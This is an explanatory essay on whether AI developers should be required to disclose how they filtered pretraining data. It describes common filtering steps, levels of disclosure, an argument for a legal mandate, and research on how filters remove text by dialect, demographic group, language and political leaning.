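# Should AI developers be required to disclose how they filtered pretraining data?

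## What pretraining filters do

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to do this mainly in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from a very large collection of documents, most of them web pages. Later stages, called post-training, turn the pretrained model into an assistant with particular behaviour. Developers measure training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and recent large models learn from tens of trillions of them.

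Raw web text contains menus, advertisements, spam, pornography and gibberish, along with many copies of the same page. Before pretraining, the developer runs this text through a series of filters, which are rules or classifiers that select which documents stay in the training set. Quality filters keep text that the developer expects to make the model more capable, while safety filters remove toxic, illegal or hazardous text. Filters usually discard far more than they keep, so they help determine what a model can learn and whose writing it learns from.

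The EU AI Act and California's AB 2013 already require developers to publish some facts about their training data, but few companies voluntarily disclose how they filtered it. Outsiders know how filtering works mostly from a handful of projects that published their methods. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how Hugging Face built a 15-trillion-token dataset from the web. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) does the same for the DCLM dataset. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step behind a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

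### From web page to cleaned text

The usual starting point is Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots that has grown since 2007. A program first removes the HTML from each page and keeps the text. This step already loses some material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from the company Reflection, says the company wrote its own extraction program because open ones often corrupt or drop mathematics and computer code.

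Language identification uses a small classifier to estimate the probability that a page is in a given language, and the developer sets the minimum for keeping the page. Hugging Face's team kept a page as English if the probability was at least 0.65, and the Olmo team later used the same threshold.

Address blocklists remove pages based only on their web addresses. Hugging Face's team used a ready-made list of adult sites. The Olmo team removed pages whose addresses contained banned words or parts of words, using lists from two earlier datasets. When a team borrows a list, people outside the project in effect decide which pages are removed.

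Rule-based cleaning filters text by surface features, such as word count, average word length, the share of characters that are letters and the share of lines that are repeated. Many of the cut-offs are copied from earlier datasets. Penedo and colleagues took one set unchanged from MassiveText, a 2021 DeepMind dataset, and then searched for more. They computed over 50 statistics on a better and a worse sample of web text and found 16 candidate cut-offs that separated the two. They then trained small models on the text that each candidate left, and adopted the three rules that raised benchmark scores most. One of these drops a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation. Together, the rules removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average score by about 1%. The team rejected an older rule that deletes every line without closing punctuation, which gave a large gain on one benchmark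 but removed around 30% of all tokens.

A rule of this kind works only on text similar to what it was designed for. Reflection found that the standard MassiveText rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in the mathematics, code and science pages it had selected for Beam. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes a shared set of rules that removed 12% of a corpus of dialect text and 34% of a corpus written with vowel marks. A rule that counts sentences rejected classical passages because they often run on a single line without full stops. A list of bad words also matched parts of harmless words, such as *zabūn* ("customer"). Staff read samples of the rejected documents and found them overwhelmingly valid, so they set separate cut-offs for each source, which kept over 99% of both corpora. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports that the filter for a German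 model removed a page only when the proportion of profane words passed a set limit, so one isolated word did not remove the whole document.

Removal of duplicates compares documents with each other. For exact copies, the developer computes a short fingerprint of each text and keeps one document per fingerprint. For near-copies, most teams use a method called MinHash. It cuts each document into overlapping runs of words and computes many fingerprints from them, in such a way that two documents agree on any one fingerprint with probability J, where J is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two together. Hugging Face's team used runs of five words and 112 fingerprints in 14 groups of eight, and counted two documents as duplicates if they agreed on all eight fingerprints in any group. The chance that a pair matches is then

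1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴

which comes to about 5% when J is 0.5, 77% when it is 0.75 and nearly 100% when it is 0.9. There is no sharp line between a copy and an original here, only a curve whose position the staff choose.

Developers also choose how widely to search for duplicates, and open projects have made different choices. When Hugging Face's team removed duplicates across all 96 web snapshots, one old snapshot kept only a tenth of its text. A model trained on that tenth did worse than one trained on the removed text, so the team went back to removing duplicates within each snapshot. The Olmo team removed duplicates across its whole collection and later repeated the pages that scored highest for quality.

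### Classifiers and thresholds

A classifier filter scores each document, and the developer keeps only those that score at or above a threshold. Which documents remain depends on the threshold and on the classifier's training examples.

Li and colleagues tested how a filter's training examples and its threshold affect the models trained on the filtered data. Their filter is a classifier that scores pages by their words and pairs of adjacent words. They trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of "good" text and half a random sample of the web, and kept the top 10% of pages. Then they changed the good examples, trained a new seven-billion-parameter model on each resulting dataset, and compared the models' average scores on 22 tasks, scaled so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect score is 100. The model scored 41.0 when the good examples were instruction-and-answer data and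 popular posts from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and 35.7 when they came from Wikipedia. Loosening the threshold mattered less over the range they tried. Keeping the top 15% of pages gave 39.8, and keeping the top 20% gave 38.7.

"Good" here means useful for raising benchmark scores. Li and colleagues found that human judgements of quality were of limited use in picking out the best training text. Their threshold, t, is the score that marks off the top tenth of a collection, so the same page can pass in one collection and fail in another.

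To build FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, Hugging Face had a language model, Llama 3 70B, rate 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5. The prompt told the model to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages. Hugging Face then trained a smaller classifier on those ratings and used it to score the rest of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, so a prompt of a few lines defined quality for the whole dataset. The team tried several thresholds and chose 3, which gave the best balance between knowledge tests and other benchmarks.

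Two classifiers meant to measure quality can rank the same pages very differently. Reflection tested the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers on a small set of pages that its staff had labelled good or bad. It measured how often each classifier scored a random good page above a random bad one, where guessing would give 0.50. DCLM's classifier reached 0.65 and FineWeb-Edu's 0.52, against 0.91 for Reflection's own. The comparison isn't neutral, because the staff had picked the pages to expose failures and had built their classifier around the same idea of quality. But it does show that the word "quality" alone conveys little about how a filter ranks pages. In a fairer test, Reflection trained models using the rankings and found that, on general web text, using its classifier instead of DCLM's was equivalent to having about 1.35 times as much computing power.

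### Hazards, personal data, opt-outs and test questions

Safety filters often combine a word list with a classifier, because word lists take little compute but are imprecise. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 specialist documents, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. In their strict version, they removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, used for a smaller final batch of training data, a classifier trained partly on expert-labelled examples re-examined the flagged documents. This reduced the share removed from that batch from 9.36% to 4.96%, so the classifier classified nearly half of the flagged documents as harmless. The researchers set the cut-offs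 for both filters and deliberately erred towards removing too much.

Developers sometimes edit personal data out of a document and sometimes drop the whole document. Hugging Face's team replaced email addresses and public IP addresses in FineWeb and left the rest of each page unchanged. For a collection of academic PDF files, the Olmo team wanted to remove bank statements but keep research articles, although both contain names and employers. The team judged files by whether documents of that type are meant for the public. One language model looked for sensitive details on the first page, another identified the type of document, and rules written by staff combined the results, which removed 4.9% of the files.

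Website owners make part of the filtering decision when they opt out through a file called robots.txt, which states which crawlers may visit, but the developer decides how broadly to apply the opt-out. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes a broad approach for the Apertus 1.5 models. If a site had blocked at least one of the common AI crawlers by January 2025, the institute also removed that site's pages from every earlier crawl back to 2013.

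Developers also search the data for text from benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, because a model trained on the questions gets a misleading score. They usually look for overlap in short runs of tokens. The Jais team scanned 149.4 million records for its main training stage and found 111,089 that matched test material. It removed only 15,689. The other matches came from text such as Quranic verses and stock instructions, which also appear in thousands of ordinary documents.

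### How much survives

The Olmo 3 figures follow web pages through most of these steps. The team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl.

| Step | What it removed | Documents removed (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Address blocklist | Spam and adult addresses | 2.3 |
| Length | Very short and very long documents | 103.4 |
| Symbols | Documents with too few letters or too many symbols | 56.5 |
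| Internal repetition | Documents that repeat themselves | 32.1 |
| Line clean-up | Documents with nothing left once boilerplate lines had gone | 7.1 |
| Language | Documents with an English score below 0.65 | 6.2 |
| Sentence rules | Documents with many suspect sentences | 9.3 |
| Exact duplicates | Identical copies | 25.9 |
| Near-duplicates | Copies with small differences | 3.0 |
| Repeated passages | Documents made up of text found elsewhere | 0.1 |

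About 38.7 billion documents, or 15% of the original pool, passed the rules and the language filter, and 9.7 billion, just under 4%, remained after the team removed duplicates. (The counts for the first seven steps add up to about three billion more than the totals imply, so they are accurate to within a per cent or two.) The team then chose how much of each topic and quality level to use, and the final training set included text from 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of the original pool.

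The table counts a page that several filters would reject only under the first one it meets. Ettinger and colleagues ran the slow language classifier near the end to save money. As they noted, the order of the filters does not affect the final result, but it does affect the counts. The 6.2 billion documents in the language row are the non-English pages that earlier filters had missed, and the crawl surely contained many more.

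Other projects count in tokens and from different starting points, so their totals are only roughly comparable. FineWeb had about 36 trillion tokens after filtering by language, web address and a first set of quality rules, 20 trillion after removal of duplicates, 15 trillion after further rules and 1.3 trillion in the educational subset. DCLM went from 240 trillion to 3.8 trillion. Beam's English web text shrank from 111 trillion tokens to 52.7 trillion after removal of near-duplicates, then to 19.5 trillion after rules and 9.7 trillion after classifiers. Such losses matter more for smaller languages, which have less text to begin with. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) reports that the last two steps alone cut its European Portuguese collection from 176 billion tokens to 41 billion.

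### The arithmetic of uneven retention

An overall survival figure conceals differences between kinds of text. The retention rate is the share of documents of a given kind that survives a filter. Suppose that a group's pages make up a share p of a crawl, that the filter keeps a fraction a of them, and that it keeps a fraction b of everything else. The group's share afterwards is

p' = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

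In a hypothetical crawl of one million pages, one group wrote 20,000, or 2%. A filter that keeps 30% of the group's pages and 60% of the rest leaves 6,000 pages by the group and 588,000 by others, so the group's share falls to about 1%. A second filter with the same two rates leaves 1,800 and 352,800 pages, and the share falls to about 0.5%.

The pattern is easier to see in odds, meaning the number of the group's pages divided by the number of everyone else's. Each filter multiplies the odds by a/b, here one half, so n such filters multiply them by (a/b)ⁿ. Several mild filters can together reduce the odds greatly. This assumes that the second filter's rates hold for the pages the first one left. If both filters test for much the same thing, most pages that pass the first will also pass the second, so little more will be lost. A filter favours a group when a is larger than b.

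Beam's published figures are a real example. After deduplication, science and engineering pages made up 7.6% of its web tokens. The later rules and classifiers kept 57% of those tokens and 15% of the others. The formula therefore gives a new share of 23.5%, which matches the published totals. This calculation is possible because Reflection published retention by subject, and the overall retention rate of 18.5% would not have been enough. Whether filters treat writing by different social groups as unevenly as they treat subjects has to be measured separately.

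### Where filtering ends

Filtering is one of several ways a developer shapes the training text. Developers first choose which sources to collect, and filters apply only to what they collected. The DCLM project separates these steps by running one contest for selecting from a fixed pool and another for adding outside material. However, the effect of adding sources can depend on the filtering. Adding Wikipedia, books and similar sources improved models trained on weakly filtered web text but slightly harmed models trained on DCLM's own strongly filtered text.

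Rewriting uses a language model to produce new text, often from existing pages. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a fully open family of models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports that most of the models were pretrained on about 22 trillion tokens, roughly 10 trillion of them synthetic text of this kind. A list of discarded documents would reveal little about the synthetic text. After pretraining, many developers now add mid-training, which continues the pretraining task on a smaller, more carefully selected collection and uses the same kinds of filter. Post-training then changes the model's behaviour through demonstrations and rewards.

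Some techniques act on individual tokens rather than whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filtering out tokens related to a dangerous subject while keeping the rest of the document. The Swiss National AI Institute keeps the whole text but excludes about one token in fifty from what the model learns to predict, so that it cannot memorise long passages word for word. This removes no text, so it is a training method rather than a filter.

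Weighting is the hardest case to classify. Developers rarely use each surviving document exactly once. In one example from the Olmo team, the lowest-scoring 40% of pages get a weight of zero, and the weight then rises with quality until the top 5% appear seven times. An ordinary filter gives every document a weight of either zero or one. If a developer gives a source a weight of 0.01, the developer could truthfully list it among the training data, even though 99 in every 100 of its documents are left out of training. Dropping them at random rather than by a threshold makes little difference to the model. It therefore makes sense to count any weight below one as a filter and to treat repetition separately. The formula above covers both if a and b stand for average weights, which may exceed one.

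Text in languages other than English made up 12% of the tokens that passed all of Beam's filters, but only 5% of the tokens used to train the model. After filtering, Reflection gave that text an average weight of 0.71, compared with 1.51 for English web text and still higher weights for code and science. More than a quarter of the multilingual text that passed every filter went unused. A law requiring developers to disclose each language's share before and after all selection would reveal this change, which a law covering only rules and classifiers would miss.

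## What it means to disclose a filter, and the argument for requiring it

A filtering disclosure is information that a developer gives to someone outside the company about its filters, their purposes or their effects. Disclosures can differ in what they cover, how detailed they are and who receives them, so two people who both want developers to "disclose their filters" may want very different things.

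A filter has a rule, a reason and an effect on the data, and a developer can disclose any one of these without the others. *Blueprint of the template for the summary of content* (Warso, Gahntz and Keller, 2024) proposes a form for the EU AI Act's public summary that covers all three. Developers would describe how they included and removed text, such as the measures they used to set a cut-off, and why. They would also explain how processing may have changed the make-up of the data. The form includes sampling methods such as under- and over-sampling, so it would also cover sampling weights that leave most of a source unused.

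### A ladder of disclosure levels

The level of detail in a disclosure matters. Suppose a developer builds a filter to keep pornography out of a collection of 10 billion web pages. The table lists what the developer could disclose about the filter, from least to most revealing.

| Disclosure level | What the developer discloses about the invented filter |
|---|---|
| 1. That filtering took place | "We filtered our web data before training." |
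| 2. Kinds and purposes of filters | A safety filter removed sexually explicit pages, to make the model less likely to produce such text. |
| 3. Criteria and thresholds | The filter dropped a page if it contained at least three terms from a list of 400 and a classifier rated it at least 70% likely to be pornographic. |
| 4. Retention rates | The filter kept 97% of all pages, 99% of news pages and 72% of pages about sexual and reproductive health. |
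| 5. Blocklists, classifiers and code | The 400 terms, the trained classifier and the program that applies them. |
| 6. Samples of removed text | 1,000 pages drawn at random from the 300 million that the filter removed. |
| 7. Access to the data | A searchable copy of all 10 billion pages, each marked as kept or removed. |

The bare statement that data was filtered is nearly useless, because every developer filters its web data. The stated purpose identifies the subject to worry about, but the filter may also have removed things the developer didn't mean to remove. The criteria show that a page had to fail both tests to be removed, so the word list alone never removed anything. The 70% threshold is harder to interpret, because the developer's own classifier defines the scale.

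Retention rates show how much a filter removed, but not why. If the collection held 20 million pages on sexual and reproductive health and the filter kept 72% of them, it removed 5.6 million. Disclosing the word list and classifier could explain the loss. For example, the list might contain "breast" and "intercourse", and the developer might have trained the classifier on few medical pages. With the word list and classifier, a clinic could also run its own leaflets through the filter. If the raw pages came from Common Crawl, which is public, outsiders could work out retention rates for groups that the developer never measured.

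Samples let people read some of what the filter removed. Here, only about 19 of the 1,000 sampled pages would concern sexual or reproductive health. That is enough to see whether they are clinic leaflets or something else, but too few for precise estimates. Full access would let people answer almost any question about what the filter removed, including whether it removed a particular page.

The levels of disclosure are only roughly ordered by how much of its work the developer reveals, and a developer can skip levels. It could publish retention rates while keeping its criteria secret, or publish code without measuring retention. Retention rates depend on choices that the developer would need to state, such as how it sorted pages into topics and whether it counted them before or after the other filters.

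*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the third edition of an annual scoring of companies that develop large general-purpose models. Its widely used transparency criteria cover parts of this ladder. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied 24 of them to the pretraining of 41 model releases. It credited 28 releases for stating the purpose of each processing method and 20 for explaining how the developer carried out the method, but only three for disclosing the mix of subjects and two for the mix of languages. A release could get full marks for both mixes without disclosing retention rates, because those criteria concern only the text left after filtering.

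### Datasheets, data statements and data cards

Researchers began proposing standard documents for datasets in 2018. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. It contains questions for a dataset's creators to answer. On preprocessing, it asks whether they removed any items, whether they saved the raw data, and whether others can obtain the raw data and the software. It also asks whether the preprocessing could affect later uses, for instance by leading to unfair treatment of a group. The question about raw data is especially useful for filters, because someone who sees only the finished dataset cannot tell what is missing.

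Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, designed a format for documenting language data. It had no separate heading for preprocessing, but under "curation rationale" dataset creators were to explain which texts they included and why, including any later selection from the original collection. One worked example describes roughly 19,000 tweets that researchers had labelled for a study of hate speech. The researchers had found tweets by searching for contentious terms, which they first gathered from feminist Facebook groups and then extended using the search results and their own intuition. A reader who knows this can guess which kinds of hate speech the search was likely to miss.

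In *A Guide for Writing Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, which describes the second version of the format, Bender, Friedman and McMillan-Major (2021) tell creators to list the topics, keywords or other filters they used and the reason for each. They recommend putting technical details, such as the exact search terms, under a separate heading as an ordered list of steps. Neither datasheets nor data statements call for creators to report what share of each kind of text a filter removed.

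*Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) describes a shorter format developed at Google, where the researchers worked with 12 teams on 22 cards. Their template has 31 themes, two of which cover filtering, and they recommend asking about each theme at three depths. "Telescopes" are broad questions with yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers, "periscopes" ask for details such as sizes and sources, and "microscopes" ask for the reasoning behind decisions. For the invented filter, the three questions might be whether the developer filtered sexual content, what share of pages it removed and why it chose 70%. The researchers found the broad questions easiest to answer but least useful. Questions about reasoning were the hardest, because staff had to put unwritten knowledge into words, but the answers helped readers judge risks.

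They also saw teams copy finished cards from similar datasets, which produced identical but inaccurate answers, and write "N/A" when they were unsure.

All of these formats were voluntary. Their main readers were people deciding whether to use a dataset, who could often inspect it themselves. People choosing a commercial language model usually can't inspect its training data, so they have to rely on the documentation.

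### Where filtering falls in a wider scheme

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, classify data transparency of every kind, including disclosures about copyright and personal data. They divide it into documentation and access:

- Dataset information (level 1a) describes the data's size, sources and processing, and whether it includes synthetic, personal or copyrighted material.
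- Supply chain information (1b) covers how and from whom the developer obtained the data, including consent, licences, vendors and the pay of data workers.
- Membership access (2a) lets someone ask whether a given document is in the training data and get a yes or no.
- Subset access (2b) provides part of the data, or the means of producing part of it.
- Full access (2c) provides the entire dataset used in at least one part of the model's development.

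Shen and colleagues list filtering under dataset information, as a form of data processing alongside cleaning and the removal of personal information. The first four levels of the ladder, from the bare statement to retention rates, fit within that single entry. Some filtering may also belong under supply chain information, for example when a developer buys a dataset that a vendor has already filtered.

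Code and blocklists are harder to classify. Shen and colleagues mention source code as something regulators could inspect to check a developer's account of its processing. But they count "transformations of public datasets" as subset access, and a filter's code lets others produce one from a public archive.

Their access levels cover the text a developer used, but someone studying a filter also needs the text it removed. If a membership query returns "no", the developer may have filtered the page out or may never have collected it. Full access to the training set doesn't show what the filter removed either. Shen and colleagues write that full access would imply the lower levels of transparency, but for filters this is true only if the developer also provides the raw collection or a record of what it discarded. The top two levels of the ladder therefore include removed text.

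Shen and colleagues match each policy goal to the least disclosure that would serve it. They consider documentation enough for people who want to know what steps a developer took to improve data quality. An auditor who wants to judge how well the data represents a population would need a large random sample or the whole dataset.

### Who receives the disclosure

A public disclosure is available to everyone, including competitors, but few people can use a technical one. Pushkarna and colleagues intended data cards only for readers with access to technical expertise, and thought ordinary users of a product needed different explanations. Shen and colleagues expect complete disclosures would overwhelm the average consumer. They recommend designing them for journalists, academics and nonprofit organisations, who can explain the details.

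Companies that build on a model have narrower needs. A firm making a patient-information service would want to know that the invented filter removed 28% of pages on sexual and reproductive health, and might not care about the other filters. The developer could tell its customers this under a confidentiality agreement.

Vetted researchers are outsiders whom a regulator or the developer has approved and who accept conditions on what they may publish. They could work with classifiers, samples or the data itself. The EU already has a similar arrangement for social media. Its Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to share data with external researchers (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024, *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*).

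Regulators can receive the most information, because the law can compel developers to hand over code and data and require officials to keep them secret. Governments have chosen different audiences for disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues compared six policies on AI transparency in early 2024 and found that three directed information only to the public, while a US executive order directed it only to the government. Canada's voluntary code directed it to the public and firms, and the EU AI Act directed it to the public, firms and government.

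Who sees a disclosure can matter as much as how detailed it is. A developer may lose less by showing a regulator its entire filtering code than by publishing a single threshold that competitors can copy. A law could require developers to publish retention rates but show their code only to regulators.

### The argument for a mandate

People may want filtering disclosure for several reasons. Writers may feel entitled to know that a company discarded their work, whatever the effect on the model, and scientists may want to reproduce a result. The most general case for a legal duty, however, rests on the model's behaviour:

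1. Pretraining filters shape how a model behaves.
2. Outsiders cannot cheaply learn the same things by testing the finished model.
3. A disclosure that developers could feasibly make would help outsiders to anticipate the model's behaviour.
4. Present legal duties and voluntary practice do not supply that disclosure.
5. The costs of the disclosure are bearable.
6. Someone can check whether developers have complied.

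Therefore, the law should require developers to make the disclosure.

The first premise is causal. For the invented filter, it means that removing some health pages changes how the finished model answers questions about, say, contraception, even after post-training and with 72% of such pages still in the data.

The second premise compares disclosure with its main alternative, testing the model. A company could ask the model 500 questions about contraception and grade its answers. If such tests reveal everything that matters, nobody needs to know about the filter. Disclosure is more useful if testing is expensive, or if people wouldn't think to test the subject until they saw the retention rate.

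The third premise requires more than the first, because filters could have large effects that nobody can predict from a description of them. The third premise would be supported if people who had read the disclosure predicted those effects better than people who had not.

The argument needs its fourth premise because a new legal duty would add little if developers already published the information or existing laws already required it. To show that voluntary openness has declined, supporters can cite *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, in which the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier.

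The fifth premise is about the drawbacks of disclosure for developers and for everyone else. Bommasani and colleagues list three reasons a developer might withhold information: the expense of producing it, the risk of legal liability and the risk of helping competitors. Free-speech objections concern whether a government may compel disclosure at all, and security objections concern the risk that people might use what is disclosed to cause harm.

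The sixth premise concerns whether disclosures are honest and accurate. An outsider who reads that the filter kept 72% of health pages has no obvious way to confirm the figure from the model's answers, so a disclosure requirement needs someone with the access and skill to check it.

The last four premises must all be true of the same disclosure. Defending the third for full access to the data and the fifth for a one-sentence statement would not support any actual law. Supporters need at least one combination of content, detail and audience that is informative, currently missing, not too burdensome and checkable. Opponents who accept the first two premises must show that every combination fails at least one of these tests, so an objection to publishing blocklists, for example, does not by itself defeat the case for requiring developers to report retention rates.

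## Whose language and views filters remove

The argument's first premise is that pretraining filters shape how a model behaves. To affect social bias, a filter must keep a smaller share of some groups' text than of others', and a model trained on what remains must then serve those groups worse or describe them differently. Researchers have studied what filters remove far more than how the removal affects models. Anyone with a public crawl and a copy of a filter can count what it removes, but testing the effect on models requires training them.

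### Word lists

C4 is a dataset that Google researchers built from one 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. One of its filters dropped every page that contained any word on a public list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made without this filter and found that it had removed 30 million of 395 million documents.

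A classifier developed from 60 million tweets and census data about where people posted them estimated each document's dialect. The word list removed 42% of the documents labelled African American English, a variety with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. It removed 32% of Hispanic-aligned English and only 6.2% of White-aligned English. In the formula for uneven retention, this one filter multiplied the odds of African American English against White-aligned English by 0.58/0.938, or about 0.62. Only 31% of a sample of removed documents fell into largely sexual clusters, and others concerned medicine, science, law or politics.

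The dialect labels are unreliable. For *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers read C4 documents that the same classifier had labelled African American English. They found features of the dialect in at most 45% of the documents at any level of classifier confidence, and in only 23% at the highest level. Many of the other documents were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The 42% figure therefore partly describes pages that only resemble the dialect, and the true rate could be higher or lower. Still, a second classifier, which detects grammatical constructions, supports the direction of the result. All 17 constructions it checked for, such as leaving out "is" in "he running", were rarer after filtering with the word list.

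In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested C4's list alongside three other harm filters on sentences from a 2024 crawl. The list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. It also flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central Americans.

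Those rates are so high because the researchers calculated them only on the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. They show which filter caught a group's sentences, not what share of all such sentences a developer would lose. A group's rate can be high simply because the other three filters rarely flag its sentences. The results also differed by filter. A list of slurs flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones (3.5% versus 5.7%), and a toxicity classifier from the Allen Institute for AI flagged the two at similar rates. An outsider who knew only that a developer had used "a word list" could not tell which groups it affected.

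### Quality classifiers

A quality classifier relies on examples of good text rather than a list of forbidden words, and those examples come from particular writers. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, they included Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this classifier from OpenAI's published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 US high schools. They then matched each school to census data.

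Articles scored higher if the school was larger or in a richer, more urban or better-educated area. With other factors held constant, a newspaper in an entirely rural county scored about seven percentage points below one in an entirely urban county, while doubling local home values was associated with a rise of only one point. All the factors together explained 14% of the variation between schools. Scores also depended heavily on subject and style. Among opinion pieces, doubling an article's length raised its score by nine points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by five. Part of the gap between schools may therefore reflect what students wrote about and how formally they wrote.

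School newspapers are an unusual kind of text. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) covered much more of the web in *AboutMe*, collecting 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page. They extracted each website author's occupation, interests and location from that page, then ran ten filters on another page from the same site. Six were quality filters and four were classifiers for identifying English.

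The quality classifiers partly sorted pages by subject. With a classifier like GPT-3's, 38% of pages by news correspondents landed in the top-scoring tenth, while 33% of pages by home inspectors landed in the bottom tenth. If occupation made no difference, both figures would be about 10%. The favoured occupations changed with the examples of good text. A classifier based on pages linked from Reddit favoured game developers, and one based on Wikipedia favoured sopranos and conductors. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower with all five quality classifiers.

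The English classifiers tended to give pages from Asia low scores, even after Lucy and colleagues adjusted for subject and length. One classifier was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the low-scoring pages mixed English with another language, and in others the classifiers misclassified names of people, places and products as foreign text. The true gap may be larger, because the dataset contained only pages that one common classifier had already classified as English.

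Two findings by Lucy and colleagues suggest that filters don't simply favour the powerful. Nearly all the filters favoured individuals over organisations, even within the same subject, although the researchers had expected organisations' polished writing to do better. They also found no significant link between a country's economic output and its pages' scores.

More recent filters show a similar pattern for dialect. Deas and colleagues ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on web pages that the tweet-based classifier confidently labelled as African American English or White-aligned English. Thirteen gave the African American English pages lower average scores. Two of the other three used Wikipedia as an example of good text, so using formal text as a reference does not always lead to lower scores for the dialect. Page length could explain part of the difference in scores, since pages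 averaged about 510 words or tokens in one group and 785 in the other.

Researchers found that about 0.03% of documents in the finished FineWeb dataset were labelled African American English. In its educational subset, FineWeb-Edu, the share was 0.0009%, roughly a thirtieth as large. This comparison doesn't show whether the filter disfavors the dialect itself, because a classifier that selects school-like text will discard most casual writing in any dialect.

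Harm filters and quality filters can have opposite effects. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on web text that mentioned people with entries in Wikidata, a public database. The table shows the percentage of text about each group that four of the filters removed. "Post-colonial" is their term for people from formerly colonised countries and minorities in Western ones.

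| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Toxicity classifier (fastText) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Quality filter based on web text | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

They concluded that filtering affects women most, which is true of the harm filters. But the quality filters removed far more text, and more of it was about men. If a developer used C4's list and then the web-text quality filter, and each filter's rates held for text that had passed the other, the odds that a mention is of a Western woman rather than a Western man would rise by a factor of (0.958/0.977) × (0.669/0.554), or about 1.18. An audit of the harm filter alone would suggest that women's share had fallen.

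### Smaller languages

For languages with little text online, filters can determine whether a usable dataset exists. Language classifiers sometimes mistake pages in a widely used language for pages in a related, less common one. Because the widely used language has so many more pages, these mistakes can make up over 90% of the less common language's dataset, according to *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes Hugging Face's multilingual successor to FineWeb.

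The FineWeb2 team listed words that are common in each language and rare in others, then measured the share of documents containing none of them. The share exceeded 10% for roughly a third of about 1,900 languages. The team removed those documents, and a manual check of three languages found that the share of correctly identified text rose by almost 30% for some. This extra filter helped small languages, because without it a model would have learned from text in a neighbouring language labelled as theirs. *HPLT 3.0* (2025), which describes another multilingual collection, also reports difficulty telling closely related languages apart.

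Quality filters more often remove text in small languages. One common method is to train a simple language model on a reference text such as Wikipedia and discard pages to which the model assigns low probability. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, concludes that a pipeline of this kind effectively removes minority dialects and languages with little data. Either the language classifier is unreliable for them, or the reference text is too small to represent how people write.

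Some developers describe such effects in their own datasets. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) scores pages by how many of their five-character sequences also occur in a sample of Wikipedia. According to its documentation, this lowers the scores of news articles full of Somali names. The dataset also covers only standard Somali and omits the Maay variety. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), a multilingual dataset, drops the usual punctuation requirement for Arabic because informal Arabic web text often lacks closing punctuation.

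Strict filtering can nonetheless benefit a language as a whole. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), German models trained for several passes over a small, strictly filtered dataset consistently outperformed models trained for one pass over a larger, less filtered one. However, German has plenty of web text, and a filter could raise a model's average performance in German while discarding most regional or informal writing.

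### Political content

There is less evidence that filters favour one political side. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's classifier, and their version scored student opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election about 35 points higher than those about food. This is a difference between topics rather than political views. School newspapers in Democratic-leaning counties also scored higher on average, but this raw correlation doesn't separate politics from wealth, education and urban location. The researchers also scored about 17,600 articles from news outlets rated high or low for factual reliability and found no significant difference between the two groups.

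Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used language models to classify documents sampled from open training sets. In the four sets used before post-training, 4.5% to 6.2% of documents had a clear political leaning, with 1.66 to 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The ratio was 1.77 in the Olmo 3 pretraining data and 1.66 in the more strictly filtered Olmo 3 mid-training data. The balance of opinion on eight policy issues was also similar across the sets, although they were filtered differently. Ceron and colleagues infer that differences in data curation may have only a limited effect on overall political balance.

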